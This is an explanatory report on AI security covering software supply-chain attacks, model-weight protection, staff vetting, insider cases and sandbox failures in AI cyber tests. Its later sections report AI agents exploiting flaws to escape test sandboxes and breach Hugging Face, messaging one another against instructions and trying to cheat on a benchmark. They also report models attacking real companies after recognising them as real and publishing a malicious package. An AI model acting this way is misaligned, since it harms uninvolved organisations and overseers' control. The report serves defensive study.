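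A company can also expose itself without installing anything malicious. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent, describes model servers such as Ollama and vLLM that individuals and small teams often connect directly to untrusted networks. If such a server has no login, a stranger can use its expensive chips and may be able to copy or alter its models. Some workflow tools also let the stranger run code on the machine.

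In 2024, for example, the security company Oligo reported that attackers were taking over installations of Ray, the software behind Ray Serve. The owners had left these installations open to the internet, and Ray didn't require a login. Ray's maker, Anyscale, regarded this as a design choice because it expected customers to run Ray inside a trusted network, but some evidently ran it outside one.

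Yang and colleagues explain why an ordinary security scanner may miss a company's open servers. Many scanners lack entries for AI software and so don't recognise it. They also have trouble with its version numbers. The serving program llama.cpp, for instance, labels its builds with codes such as b7824, and a scanner designed for ordinary version numbers may wrongly report that a build is safe. Scanners built for websites mostly search for other kinds of flaw. Tencent's tool has rules for more than 75 AI components, but a company can start more simply by checking from outside its network which of its servers respond without a login.

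Copied code is harder to track. A developer who copies part of another project also copies its flaws, and later repairs to the original don't reach the copy. In late 2025, Oligo reported finding nearly the same unsafe code in serving software from Meta and Nvidia and in the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang, and concluded that developers had copied it from one project to another. Package managers don't treat copied code as a dependency, so a company could have a complete list of its packages and still not know about the copied code in its software. Cesarano and Monperrus also left copied files out of their line counts.

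### What each control misses

The table gives a rough judgement of how the main controls would have worked for a LiteLLM customer in 2026.

| Control | March release | October release |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of packages | Finds affected machines afterwards | Finds affected machines afterwards |
| Pinned version with a hash | Protects customers pinned to a clean version | Protects customers pinned to a clean version |
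| Three-day delay | Protects | Protects |
| Signature check | Could reveal an upload from outside the pipeline, if LiteLLM had already been signing releases | Fails, because the pipeline signed the release |
| Provenance record | Same as for signatures | Helps only if the record names the real source and the customer checks it |
| Rebuilding from public source | Reveals the difference | Reveals the difference |

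**Inventories.** A software bill of materials, which lists the components in a piece of software, is most useful after a security alert. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *litellm supply chain attack and securing Python dependencies* estimates that a company with one can tell in seconds instead of hours whether it is affected. Tools that compare this inventory with public lists of known flaws can't flag a malicious release until someone has added it to a list. Containers are also hard to inventory, because one container image may build on several others and no single document declares everything inside it.

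Pinning a dependency means telling the installer to accept only one exact version. LiteLLM's official container image pinned its dependencies and was not affected by the March attack, according to the company's statement in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. Pinning only a version label gives weak protection, though, because an attacker can change the code behind it. Akamai reports that when TeamPCP compromised the scanner Trivy, it changed the code behind 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's add-on for build pipelines. Anyone who had pinned one of those tags received the changed code.

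Checking a dependency against a known hash prevents an altered file from being accepted unnoticed, because any change to a file changes its hash. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends that developers pin all code dependencies with hashes and scan them before they reach training machines. But a hash can't show whether the pinned version was safe in the first place. Pinning also keeps old flaws until developers choose a newer version.

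**Delayed updates.** PyPI recommends setting installers to ignore very new releases, such as those less than three days old. A three-day delay would have been long enough to avoid both LiteLLM attacks and a related one on the telephone package telnyx, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours and 42 minutes. Waiting only helps if somebody else notices the problem in the meantime. In March a mistake in the malware crashed the machines that ran it, and Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that the theft would otherwise have continued unnoticed. Delays therefore work best against attackers who steal quickly. A state that hides a backdoor and leaves it unused for months will outlast any reasonable delay. Companies also need an exception for urgent fixes, and the update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the delay for security updates by default.

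A valid signature shows that a person or system with access to a particular key signed a file and that nobody has changed the file since. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff planned to sign releases so that customers could detect a package published with stolen registry credentials. This was a sensible response, but the October attacker controlled the pipeline and could use it to get a valid signature without forging one.

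**Provenance.** A provenance record describes where a package came from and how a build system produced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a Linux Foundation framework, grades the build process. Its first build level requires that the record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing keys away from user-defined steps. This kind of isolation addresses the weakness behind the March attack, in which a scanner could read publishing credentials.

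None of these levels shows that the source code is harmless or that the person who ordered the build was authorized to do so. In October, a record naming the look-alike repository could have alerted a careful customer, but one naming only LiteLLM's release system would have looked normal.

PyPI also advises developers to use Trusted Publishing, which replaces stored passwords with short-lived credentials tied to a particular build system. Thieves then have no stored password to steal and use weeks later, but Trusted Publishing is itself software and can have flaws. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes one in npm's version.

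**Data-only model formats.** Formats such as safetensors hold a model's numbers and their labels but no code to run. They largely solve the problem of malicious model files if the loading software refuses the older formats. They can't protect against a backdoor in the numbers. Smith and Ingram cite research on models that misbehave only after they are compressed to run on cheaper hardware. A company should therefore test the compressed version it plans to use as well as the original.

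**Rebuilding from source.** *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) compared the October release with LiteLLM's public code and found that the malicious files were not in any public commit (a recorded change to the code). A customer who had built LiteLLM from that code would not have received the malicious files. LiteLLM also found no malicious code in its main source after the March attack.

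Rebuilding seems to be the strongest of these controls, but it fails if the attacker has changed the public source, or if the compiler is doctored in the way Thompson described. It is also so much work that few companies could rebuild and compare all 11,508 packages after every update. It would be more realistic to rebuild the packages that can reach the weights or important credentials, and to keep the others away from both. Customers can't rebuild hosted services at all, because they never receive the code.

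### Keeping track of trained models

These controls assume that engineers can identify each part of a system, notice when it changes and trace where it came from. Cesarano and Monperrus describe four areas where AI systems fall short, which they call versioning, observability, traceability and verifiability.

*Versioning* means recording which versions of a system's parts work together, so that a company can return to that combination. Package managers do this for code, but they don't record that a search index works only with the model that produced it, or that a small add-on fits only one version of a larger model. A customer who uses a model through its developer's API may have no control over the model's version. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months, and customers could not return to the earlier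 version.

The *observability* gap makes such changes hard to explain. A mismatch in ordinary software often causes a crash, while an AI system with the wrong part usually keeps giving plausible answers. If engineers change the search index, the safety filter and the prompt within two weeks, they may be unable to tell which change made the answers worse. Cesarano and Monperrus want companies to label every answer with the versions of the parts that produced it. The labels would also help with security, because without them an attacker's change can look like ordinary drift.

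*Traceability* means being able to list everything that went into a model and everything others later made from it. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on it where possible, but no software linked the dataset to those models. Frameworks such as SLSA don't solve this, because they assume each product has one parent and the same inputs always give the same result. A model can have several parents, such as when a developer merges two models or trains one on another's answers.

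### Why repeating a training run settles little

*Verifiability* is the hardest of the four gaps to close, because two training runs end with different weights, and so different hashes, even when both are done honestly. This is partly because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. During training, thousands of chip operations finish in slightly different orders each time, and the AI software may choose different methods for the same calculation. These small rounding differences build up over millions of steps.

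One proposal is to measure how much the results of untampered runs differ and accept any result within that range. This could catch crude interference, but a careful attacker might plant a backdoor while keeping the result within the range. Another is to make training exactly repeatable, which Banerjee and Aarne consider promising but still a subject for research. Even if it worked, a full check would take about as much computing as the original run.

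A company could also try to keep a complete record of training. Banerjee and Aarne say it might include the weights before and after every step, the data used and the random settings, and they expect storage to become a major bottleneck. For example, a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so saving one copy after each of 500,000 steps would take a million terabytes, not counting the other information.

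Cesarano and Monperrus propose attestation, which is signed evidence about the training process. It is the most practical substitute for repeating the training run, and can show part of what a repeat run would. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that developers sign each checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, and verify it before the next stage. This prevents an intruder from swapping the file between stages unnoticed. A signed list of data sources with their hashes can show whether anyone altered the data after the company approved it.

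Attestation cannot show that the approved data was harmless. The text that Pliny the Liberator planted for DeepSeek could have passed every hash check, since it was already in the data when DeepSeek collected it. Attestation also doesn't help if the attacker controls the system that signs the evidence. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore write that SLSA and a related framework, in-toto, "do not close this gap; they relocate it". Having the chips themselves produce the evidence would reduce the need to trust the signer, but Cesarano and Monperrus say this doesn't yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

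Testing the finished model helps only partly. Banerjee and Aarne think that tests of its answers are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the tester would have to come across the input that triggers it. They have more hope for methods that examine the model's weights, although attackers could design backdoors to evade those too.

Checking a model for tampering gets easier once training ends and the weights stop changing. A company can then record a hash of the weights and regularly compare it with the hash of the model it is serving, which would reveal a swapped or altered file. Banerjee and Aarne also want several people to approve each new model before release. The October attack on LiteLLM shows how such a rule can fail, since one intruder with two stolen tokens counted as two people.

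## Limiting what suppliers, staff and stolen credentials can reach

An attacker with a valid login doesn't need a flaw in the AI system, and their activity looks like an employee's work. Bribed or planted employees don't have to steal a login, and neither do dishonest workers at a supplier that has its own account. AI agents can also use stolen logins, which the security company Sophos calls "as useful a shortcut for a machine as for a person".

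Three cases from 2026 involved a supplier's access, suppliers' software and an employee. Nobody is known to have reached model weights in any of them, but the cases differ in how close anyone came and in what else was at risk.

### Mythos Preview through a contractor

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, including Apple and Goldman Sachs, because its skill at finding vulnerabilities could help attackers as well as defenders. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) summarises press reports that a handful of outsiders started using it the same day. They belonged to a private group on the chat service Discord that looks for unreleased models, and they showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. They used several methods to get in, one of which relied on the access of a person who worked for an Anthropic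 contractor.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond that environment or affected its own systems.

According to this account, the group could use the model but not copy it, so Anthropic could end the group's access by closing the route it had used. A thief with the weights could have kept the model permanently. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of what people could do with it, so securing the contractor's environment mattered as much as securing the storage system that held the weights.

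*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay published after the incident, estimates that frontier AI companies are roughly at RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. The Mythos case is not evidence for or against that estimate, because RAND's levels describe protection against theft of the weights. But it shows that a company can protect its weights well and still lose control of who uses the model.

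### Twelve hours in Anthropic's business systems

On 26 October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. These routes ran through other companies' software for administration, sales, human resources and IT, as Chowdhary reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026). Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outsiders look for flaws and report them.

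Cathedral's draft report lists salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but said they never reached customers' conversations, Claude's answers, source code or model weights. The intrusion did expose some customers' contact and account details, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026).

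The two companies disagree about how serious this was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the national security implications, broke the rules of the bug-bounty programme and didn't disclose all of its testing. Cathedral says it followed good research practice and looked at as little data as possible. Outsiders can't easily judge, since neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws. Both also have an interest in the answer, because Cathedral sells security and Anthropic has a reputation to protect.

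Anthropic also says that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to a supplier's (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Both accounts of the timing can be true if Cathedral's 12 hours cover only the route that worked. Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off the access the same day.

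If Anthropic is right, a real barrier separated its business systems from its weights, but the business systems still held things a more hostile intruder could have used. Salary records and job offers would help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to bribe. Slack messages can include research ideas, which are much harder to keep from leaking than weights. RAND points out that a model's architecture, the structure developers choose before training, is small enough for an engineer to carry out of the company in their head.

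The IT systems may have offered an easier route to the weights than the sales systems did. Some IT tools can reset passwords or install programs on employees' laptops, so an intruder who controls one can act as almost any employee. It is not public whether the tools in this case could do this, so nobody outside the two companies can tell how many barriers to the weights remained.

### A recorder in the conference room

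On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the criminal complaint, which alleges that he had no authority to use the room but that cameras had recorded him near it about six times in September. The room had no camera, so OpenAI installed one, and according to the FBI it filmed him checking behind the television.

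The room regularly hosted talks about research, product plans and dealings with governments, according to *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026). OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the only charge, intercepting oral communications. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news article based on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, also covers a dispute about his family's travel. Prosecutors say the Saudi government paid for his wife's and child's one-way flights out of the United States, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked the flights. The defence says this person is a relative by marriage and that the wife left because of a visa problem. The complaint doesn't explain what the engineer might have wanted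 to do with any recordings.

If the allegations are true, the recorder could have captured plans and research ideas without access to a computer network. It would not have helped anyone copy the weights, which are far too large to pass on in conversation. To protect its ideas, a company also has to secure the rooms where people discuss them.

### Logins that are hard to steal or soon expire

A hardware login key is a small device that holds a secret and never reveals it. When an employee logs in, the key signs a one-time challenge tied to the website's address. A fake login page has a different address, so the signature it collects is useless on the real site. Passwords and codes sent by text message don't have this protection, because an attacker can collect them on a fake page and enter them on the real site.

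Hardware keys cost a few tens of dollars each, and every employee needs a spare. Replacing lost keys securely is harder, because attackers will impersonate employees if a convincing phone call is enough to get a new key from the help desk. A hardware key also can't protect a session after login. Malicious software on a laptop may copy the session token, which a website accepts so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page.

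Programs can't touch a physical security key, so they usually rely on stored credentials. LiteLLM's master key leaked in May 2026 and still worked in October. If it had expired after an hour, it would have been useless to the attacker. But short-lived credentials need a service that constantly issues new ones, and when that service fails, everything that depends on it stops. They also do little against an intruder who stays on a machine that is allowed to renew its own credentials.

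These measures might not have prevented the Mythos access, since a contractor's worker may have had a valid login. The company also has to limit what a valid login can do.

### Smaller permissions and separate systems

Least privilege applies to people as well as programs. A recruiter needs job applications but not research code, and a researcher who studies a model's answers doesn't need to copy its weights. Someone has to work out what access each job needs and update it as the job changes. Day to day, people also have to wait for access they don't already have. If a researcher has to wait until Monday for a dataset, the manager will be tempted to grant broad access in advance next time. Companies that want narrow permissions therefore need enough staff to answer requests quickly. They can also set temporary permissions to expire automatically.

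Putting business and research systems on separate networks limits the damage when a supplier's HR or sales software is compromised. But if the same login service or IT tool controls both networks, an intruder who takes it over can cross between them. The separation therefore also needs different accounts, different administrators and, for the most sensitive work, different computers.

Thiergart and colleagues go furthest in their SL5 draft, where the research network has no connection to outside networks and the weights sit in smaller enclaves within it. Staff would lose conveniences such as copying text from a website into their code. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that proposals which ignore such inconveniences will lead to more inertia, and recommends that companies survey their staff about the working conditions they need before tightening security. That seems sensible, because people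 tend to work around rules they find unbearable.

**Two-person approval** prevents any single login from carrying out a dangerous action, such as copying the weights to a new place. The SL5 draft requires one of the two people to be a weight custodian, an employee from the highest staff tier. It suggests enforcing the rule either with a workflow that needs both people or with a secret split between them. The split secret is harder to get around because no administrator's setting can make half of it sufficient. An approval rule in a workflow can be removed, and at LiteLLM the owner's token was enough to do so.

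Approval takes time, and someone has to be available at night. The NIST guidance that the draft builds on recommends rotating the pairs, to make collusion harder, and planning for emergencies in which waiting would endanger people. Approvers who receive fifty requests a day will stop reading them, so the rule works only if the company limits it to actions that are both rare and dangerous.

Suppliers need the same access limits as staff but often get less attention. A company should know which suppliers can log in and what each can reach, and should close each supplier's account when its contract ends. Some suppliers also handle the models themselves. The law firm Lowenstein notes that in incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, a Claude model reached the open internet from an outside supplier's test environment.

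Thiergart and colleagues want contracts to pass security requirements down to subcontractors, with checks on fourth- and fifth-party suppliers where necessary. They would also assign the supplier's developers to the same sensitivity tiers as the AI company's own staff. These requirements could exclude small suppliers that can't afford the checks, and the AI company would still depend on promises about people it has never met. Removing access that a supplier doesn't need is cheaper and more reliable than relying on a contract.

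### Five tiers of staff

The SL5 draft assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels according to how close it comes to the weights and critical infrastructure. The levels run from SenL-1, for ordinary company access, to SenL-5, for the weight custodians, and each level adds to the obligations of those below it.

| Tier | Background check | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A detailed personal disclosure form | Confidentiality and monitoring |
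| SenL-3 | The same form | Reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Two-person approval, and giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | The form and interviews | Special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

Monitoring increases in the same way, from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits to close observation of what custodians do on sensitive systems. The company repeats the background check every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest, or sooner if someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring raises a concern. A company with 3,000 employees would have to do at least 2,000 checks a year.

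SenL-5 staff may enter the protected rooms without an escort, but everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers' repair technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort the whole time. Two authorised people must always be present. This protects the equipment but also creates pressure to promote more people to SenL-5, since every repair takes up a SenL-5 staff member's time.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. Their disclosure form is modeled on the SF-86, which the US government uses for security clearances, but the company may check it only against sources that private firms can lawfully use, which don't include intelligence files. They suggest that the government could help through classified contracts, information sharing with companies, or a new law.

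Private vetting alone is probably not enough to keep out agents of the most capable states, because a trained agent can have a clean record and good references. RAND estimated that such states have more than an 80% chance of placing an agent at an average technology company. Government vetting would help but would still miss some people. Edward Snowden held a top-secret clearance and worked for a contractor when he took secret files from the US National Security Agency in 2013. US clearances are also generally limited to citizens, so requiring them would keep many foreign researchers away from the weights.

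Thiergart and colleagues argue for two-person approval partly because private vetting is weak. Requiring two approvers lets the company tolerate one bad hire, provided the other approver is honest.

### How many people may have access

A rough calculation shows why RAND's experts argued over whether to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. Suppose each person, independently of the others, has a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented rate) of working for an attacker in a given year, willingly or under pressure.

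| People with access | Chance that at least one works for an attacker | Chance that at least two do |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 3% | 0.04% |

Under two-person approval, an attacker needs two helpers. The chance of having them is considerable among 1,000 people but very small among 30 (last column).

The calculation overstates the benefit of a small group, because attackers don't choose targets at random. If only 30 people can reach the weights, a state will concentrate on those 30. In the LastPass breach, only four engineers had the keys the intruder needed, and the intruder went after one engineer's home computer. A small group is safer only if the company gives its members much better protection. The group must still be large enough to cover nights, holidays and illness.

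Part of the disagreement comes from using "access" to mean both using a model and copying its weights. RAND observes that most uses don't require reading all the weights, so a company can put a restricted interface between its staff and the files. Through it, a researcher might send questions to the model or start an approved training job, and get back answers or measurements but never the weights. This could let hundreds of people work with the model while limiting the ability to copy it to a few dozen.

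This makes the low tens more realistic, but it doesn't end the dispute. Administrators who control the servers behind the interface may be able to bypass it, so they count towards the small group. Some research also needs direct access to the weights, including fine-tuning and the study of a model's internal workings, according to Thiergart and colleagues. Their draft allows this work inside the enclaves only with code that has been tested and signed, and it bans interactive coding there. Researchers used to changing a line of code and seeing the result within seconds would have to wait for approval. The experts who called strict limits impractical would probably object to this too, although fewer people would have reason to complain.

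Restricted interfaces also do nothing for research ideas. Someone who can't copy the weights can still remember how the company trained them.

### Signs that access has grown too wide

Permissions tend to accumulate because people complain when they lack access but rarely when they have too much. An auditor can look for the following signs of excess access without special tools.

| Sign | How to check |
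|---|---|
| The company can't name everyone who can read the weights | Compare its list with the actual settings of storage systems, backups and servers |
| Its list covers only the main model | Ask about test copies and versions without safeguards |
| Old accounts still work | Look for logins by former staff and by suppliers whose contracts have ended |
| People keep permissions from earlier jobs | Compare long-serving employees with new colleagues in the same role |
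| Credentials have no owner or expiry date | Sort them by age and start with the oldest |
| One person can switch off two-person approval | Ask who can change the rule and whether that needs a second person |
| Business and research systems share an administrator | Trace what the most powerful IT account can reach |
| Supplier staff share an account | Pick an action from the logs and ask who did it |
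| Approvers never refuse | Count refusals and see how long approvals take |
| Nobody reads the access logs | Ask which unusual login or room entry staff last investigated |

Companies are most likely to overlook internal versions of their models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends a full inventory of them, including versions that researchers have trained to behave badly for safety studies. A version without safeguards may be more dangerous than the public model if stolen, but it may also be less well protected because only a small team uses it.

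The most useful single figure may be the number of accounts that have permission to read the weights but don't use it. If 400 accounts have permission and only 25 used it in the past three months, the company should justify or revoke access for each of the other 375.

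## Isolating AI models during tests and internal use

Companies also have to limit what their own AI models can reach, because models now run commands on real computers. When a company tests how well a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities, it often turns off the public version's safeguards to measure the most the model can do. The sandbox then has to keep the model away from everyone else's systems. In 2026 this isolation failed at several companies, and models broke into organisations unconnected to the tests.

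### What a sandbox is made of

The model usually runs outside the sandbox. It outputs a request for an action, such as running a program, and other software passes the request to the sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that carries it out and returns the result. An "escape" therefore normally means that the model's commands reach computers they shouldn't, while its weights stay where they were.

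The virtual computer runs on ordinary servers, and ordinary network rules decide what it can connect to. It may also need other services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that models sometimes have to install software packages during a test, so OpenAI gave its sandboxes access to Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI hosted itself. Many of the sandboxes had no internet connection of their own, but Artifactory had one to download packages. The sandboxes' isolation therefore depended on Artifactory using its connection only to fetch packages, which made Artifactory part of the trusted computing base.

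### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit software to retrieve a hidden answer. Many agents, or running copies of models, were working on separate tasks. They used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, and also left one another messages there, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of this activity came from an internal research model of similar scale.

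OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat on the test. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages came from that group. Many agents already had the right answer but kept going for days because they had read online that the test also checked how a model found it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the intrusion didn't improve the agents' scores.

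According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that Hugging Face uses to process datasets. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. At OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says that none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

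Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. On 16 July it disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on 20 July it found credentials matching some that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents four days after the disclosure and nine days after the first known access to Hugging Face's production systems.

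OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May a team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The agents' activity brought Artifactory down on 4 July. OpenAI found that an intruder had gained administrator control of Artifactory. The company rebuilt it and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

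Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders must therefore rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May and June.

OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment. It now requires risky workloads to run in stronger virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network restrictions. It also monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in tests or reinforcement learning, which it had not done in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it had learned from the incident.

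The flaws also mattered to other companies that use Artifactory. Willison (2026) points out that JFrog credited OpenAI with reporting eight vulnerabilities in its notes for the repaired version.

### Anthropic's search through old tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six runs. In each incident, Claude was told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

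In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the test's fictional target, and obtained several hundred rows of data from a live database. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

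Anthropic could at first reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic had usually reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards, and a small sample is unlikely to catch something this rare. Someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. For a 95% chance, they would have had to read about 55,000.

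The first review also missed some runs that had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting records for METR, and learned of a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched roughly 481 million records of many kinds and, according to its September assessment, found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

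| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Where the test ran | OpenAI's own research environment | Environments built by an outside supplier |
| What failed | A shared service with unknown flaws | An internet connection left open by mistake |
| How the agents worked | Many together | One at a time |
| How the company found out | A security alert, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack | A search through old records |
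| Time until the company knew | Nine days from the first access to Hugging Face's production systems | About seven months for the oldest incident |

The open connection was easier to prevent than the software flaws, since one attempt to reach a website from inside the sandbox could have revealed it. But it went unnoticed for much longer, partly because a sandbox with an open connection doesn't crash or behave strangely.

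### Poor isolation or poor conduct?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' conduct. It argued that a model told it had no internet access could mistake real systems for part of the exercise. If that fully explains the incidents, ordinary security practice would have been enough to prevent the harm.

Much of the evidence supports this view. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI couldn't have patched flaws that nobody knew about, but it could have stopped the tests in June. The agents that took over its research cluster also used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel.

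But the models also behaved poorly. Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from several points in the incident, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the systems were real. This hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company in its written reasoning, but continued the attack. The internal research model stopped during the incident but carried on in most re-runs, so it may have stopped by luck. By September, Anthropic had concluded that its models showed biased reasoning and recklessness.

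A test at the UK's AI Security Institute is even harder to explain as an operational failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there anyway. In the OpenAI incident, some agents refused to join the attack after reading the messages, while others in the same environment continued it.

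It seems that poor isolation let the models into other people's systems, which they then misused through poor conduct. A security team should still plan for models to behave badly, because it can test a network connection in minutes but can't yet predict what a model will do. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of behaviour this severe. In a simulated repeat of one scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing to do so about 30% of the time.

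OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt could make its model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. But cyber tests involve thousands of runs. If a model attacked infrastructure at a hypothetical rate of one run in ten, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about ten attacks in 10,000 runs.

### One tester, several companies

Irregular was the supplier in all four Anthropic incidents. Models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The OpenAI case involving Irregular was separate from the Hugging Face break-in, which began in OpenAI's own environment.

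Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the cases at several customers to a single test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name without noticing that it matched a real web address, and internet access was on by mistake. Irregular says its customers' later disclosures concern the same issue. But this scenario can't explain everything Anthropic found. The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July all involved an open internet connection, but they came from different scenarios.

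Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with its supplier over whether the environment had internet access, and says neither company knew about the mistake. Irregular notes that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, so an open connection isn't always an error. A customer therefore has to agree in writing on whether each test will have internet access, and then check the connection independently.

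When AI companies use the same tester, one repair can protect all of them, but one mistake can also affect all of them, even if each has an excellent security team. Good results from three AI companies are weaker evidence if they all come from the same test environment. Companies should ask their testers which parts of an environment other customers share, and require testers to warn them when any customer finds a fault.

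### The September pause and the halt that failed

OpenAI's new restrictions failed on 20 September 2026. An agent in a training run was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, but a gap in the network filtering let it reach a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

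OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It explained that its safety case, a structured argument based on evidence that a system is safe enough, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (Prokerala, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said that developers should have to provide a safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admitted that safety cases for AI are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

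The pause ended on 1 October. Later that month, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments with several layers of isolation. The company had asked its strongest models to attack these environments, and the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is much better to find these weaknesses in a supervised test than during training, but finding them also suggests that more remain.

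In November, OpenAI announced rules for the research, internal use and public release of its models. Training now takes place offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The company can also halt the output of models in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article.

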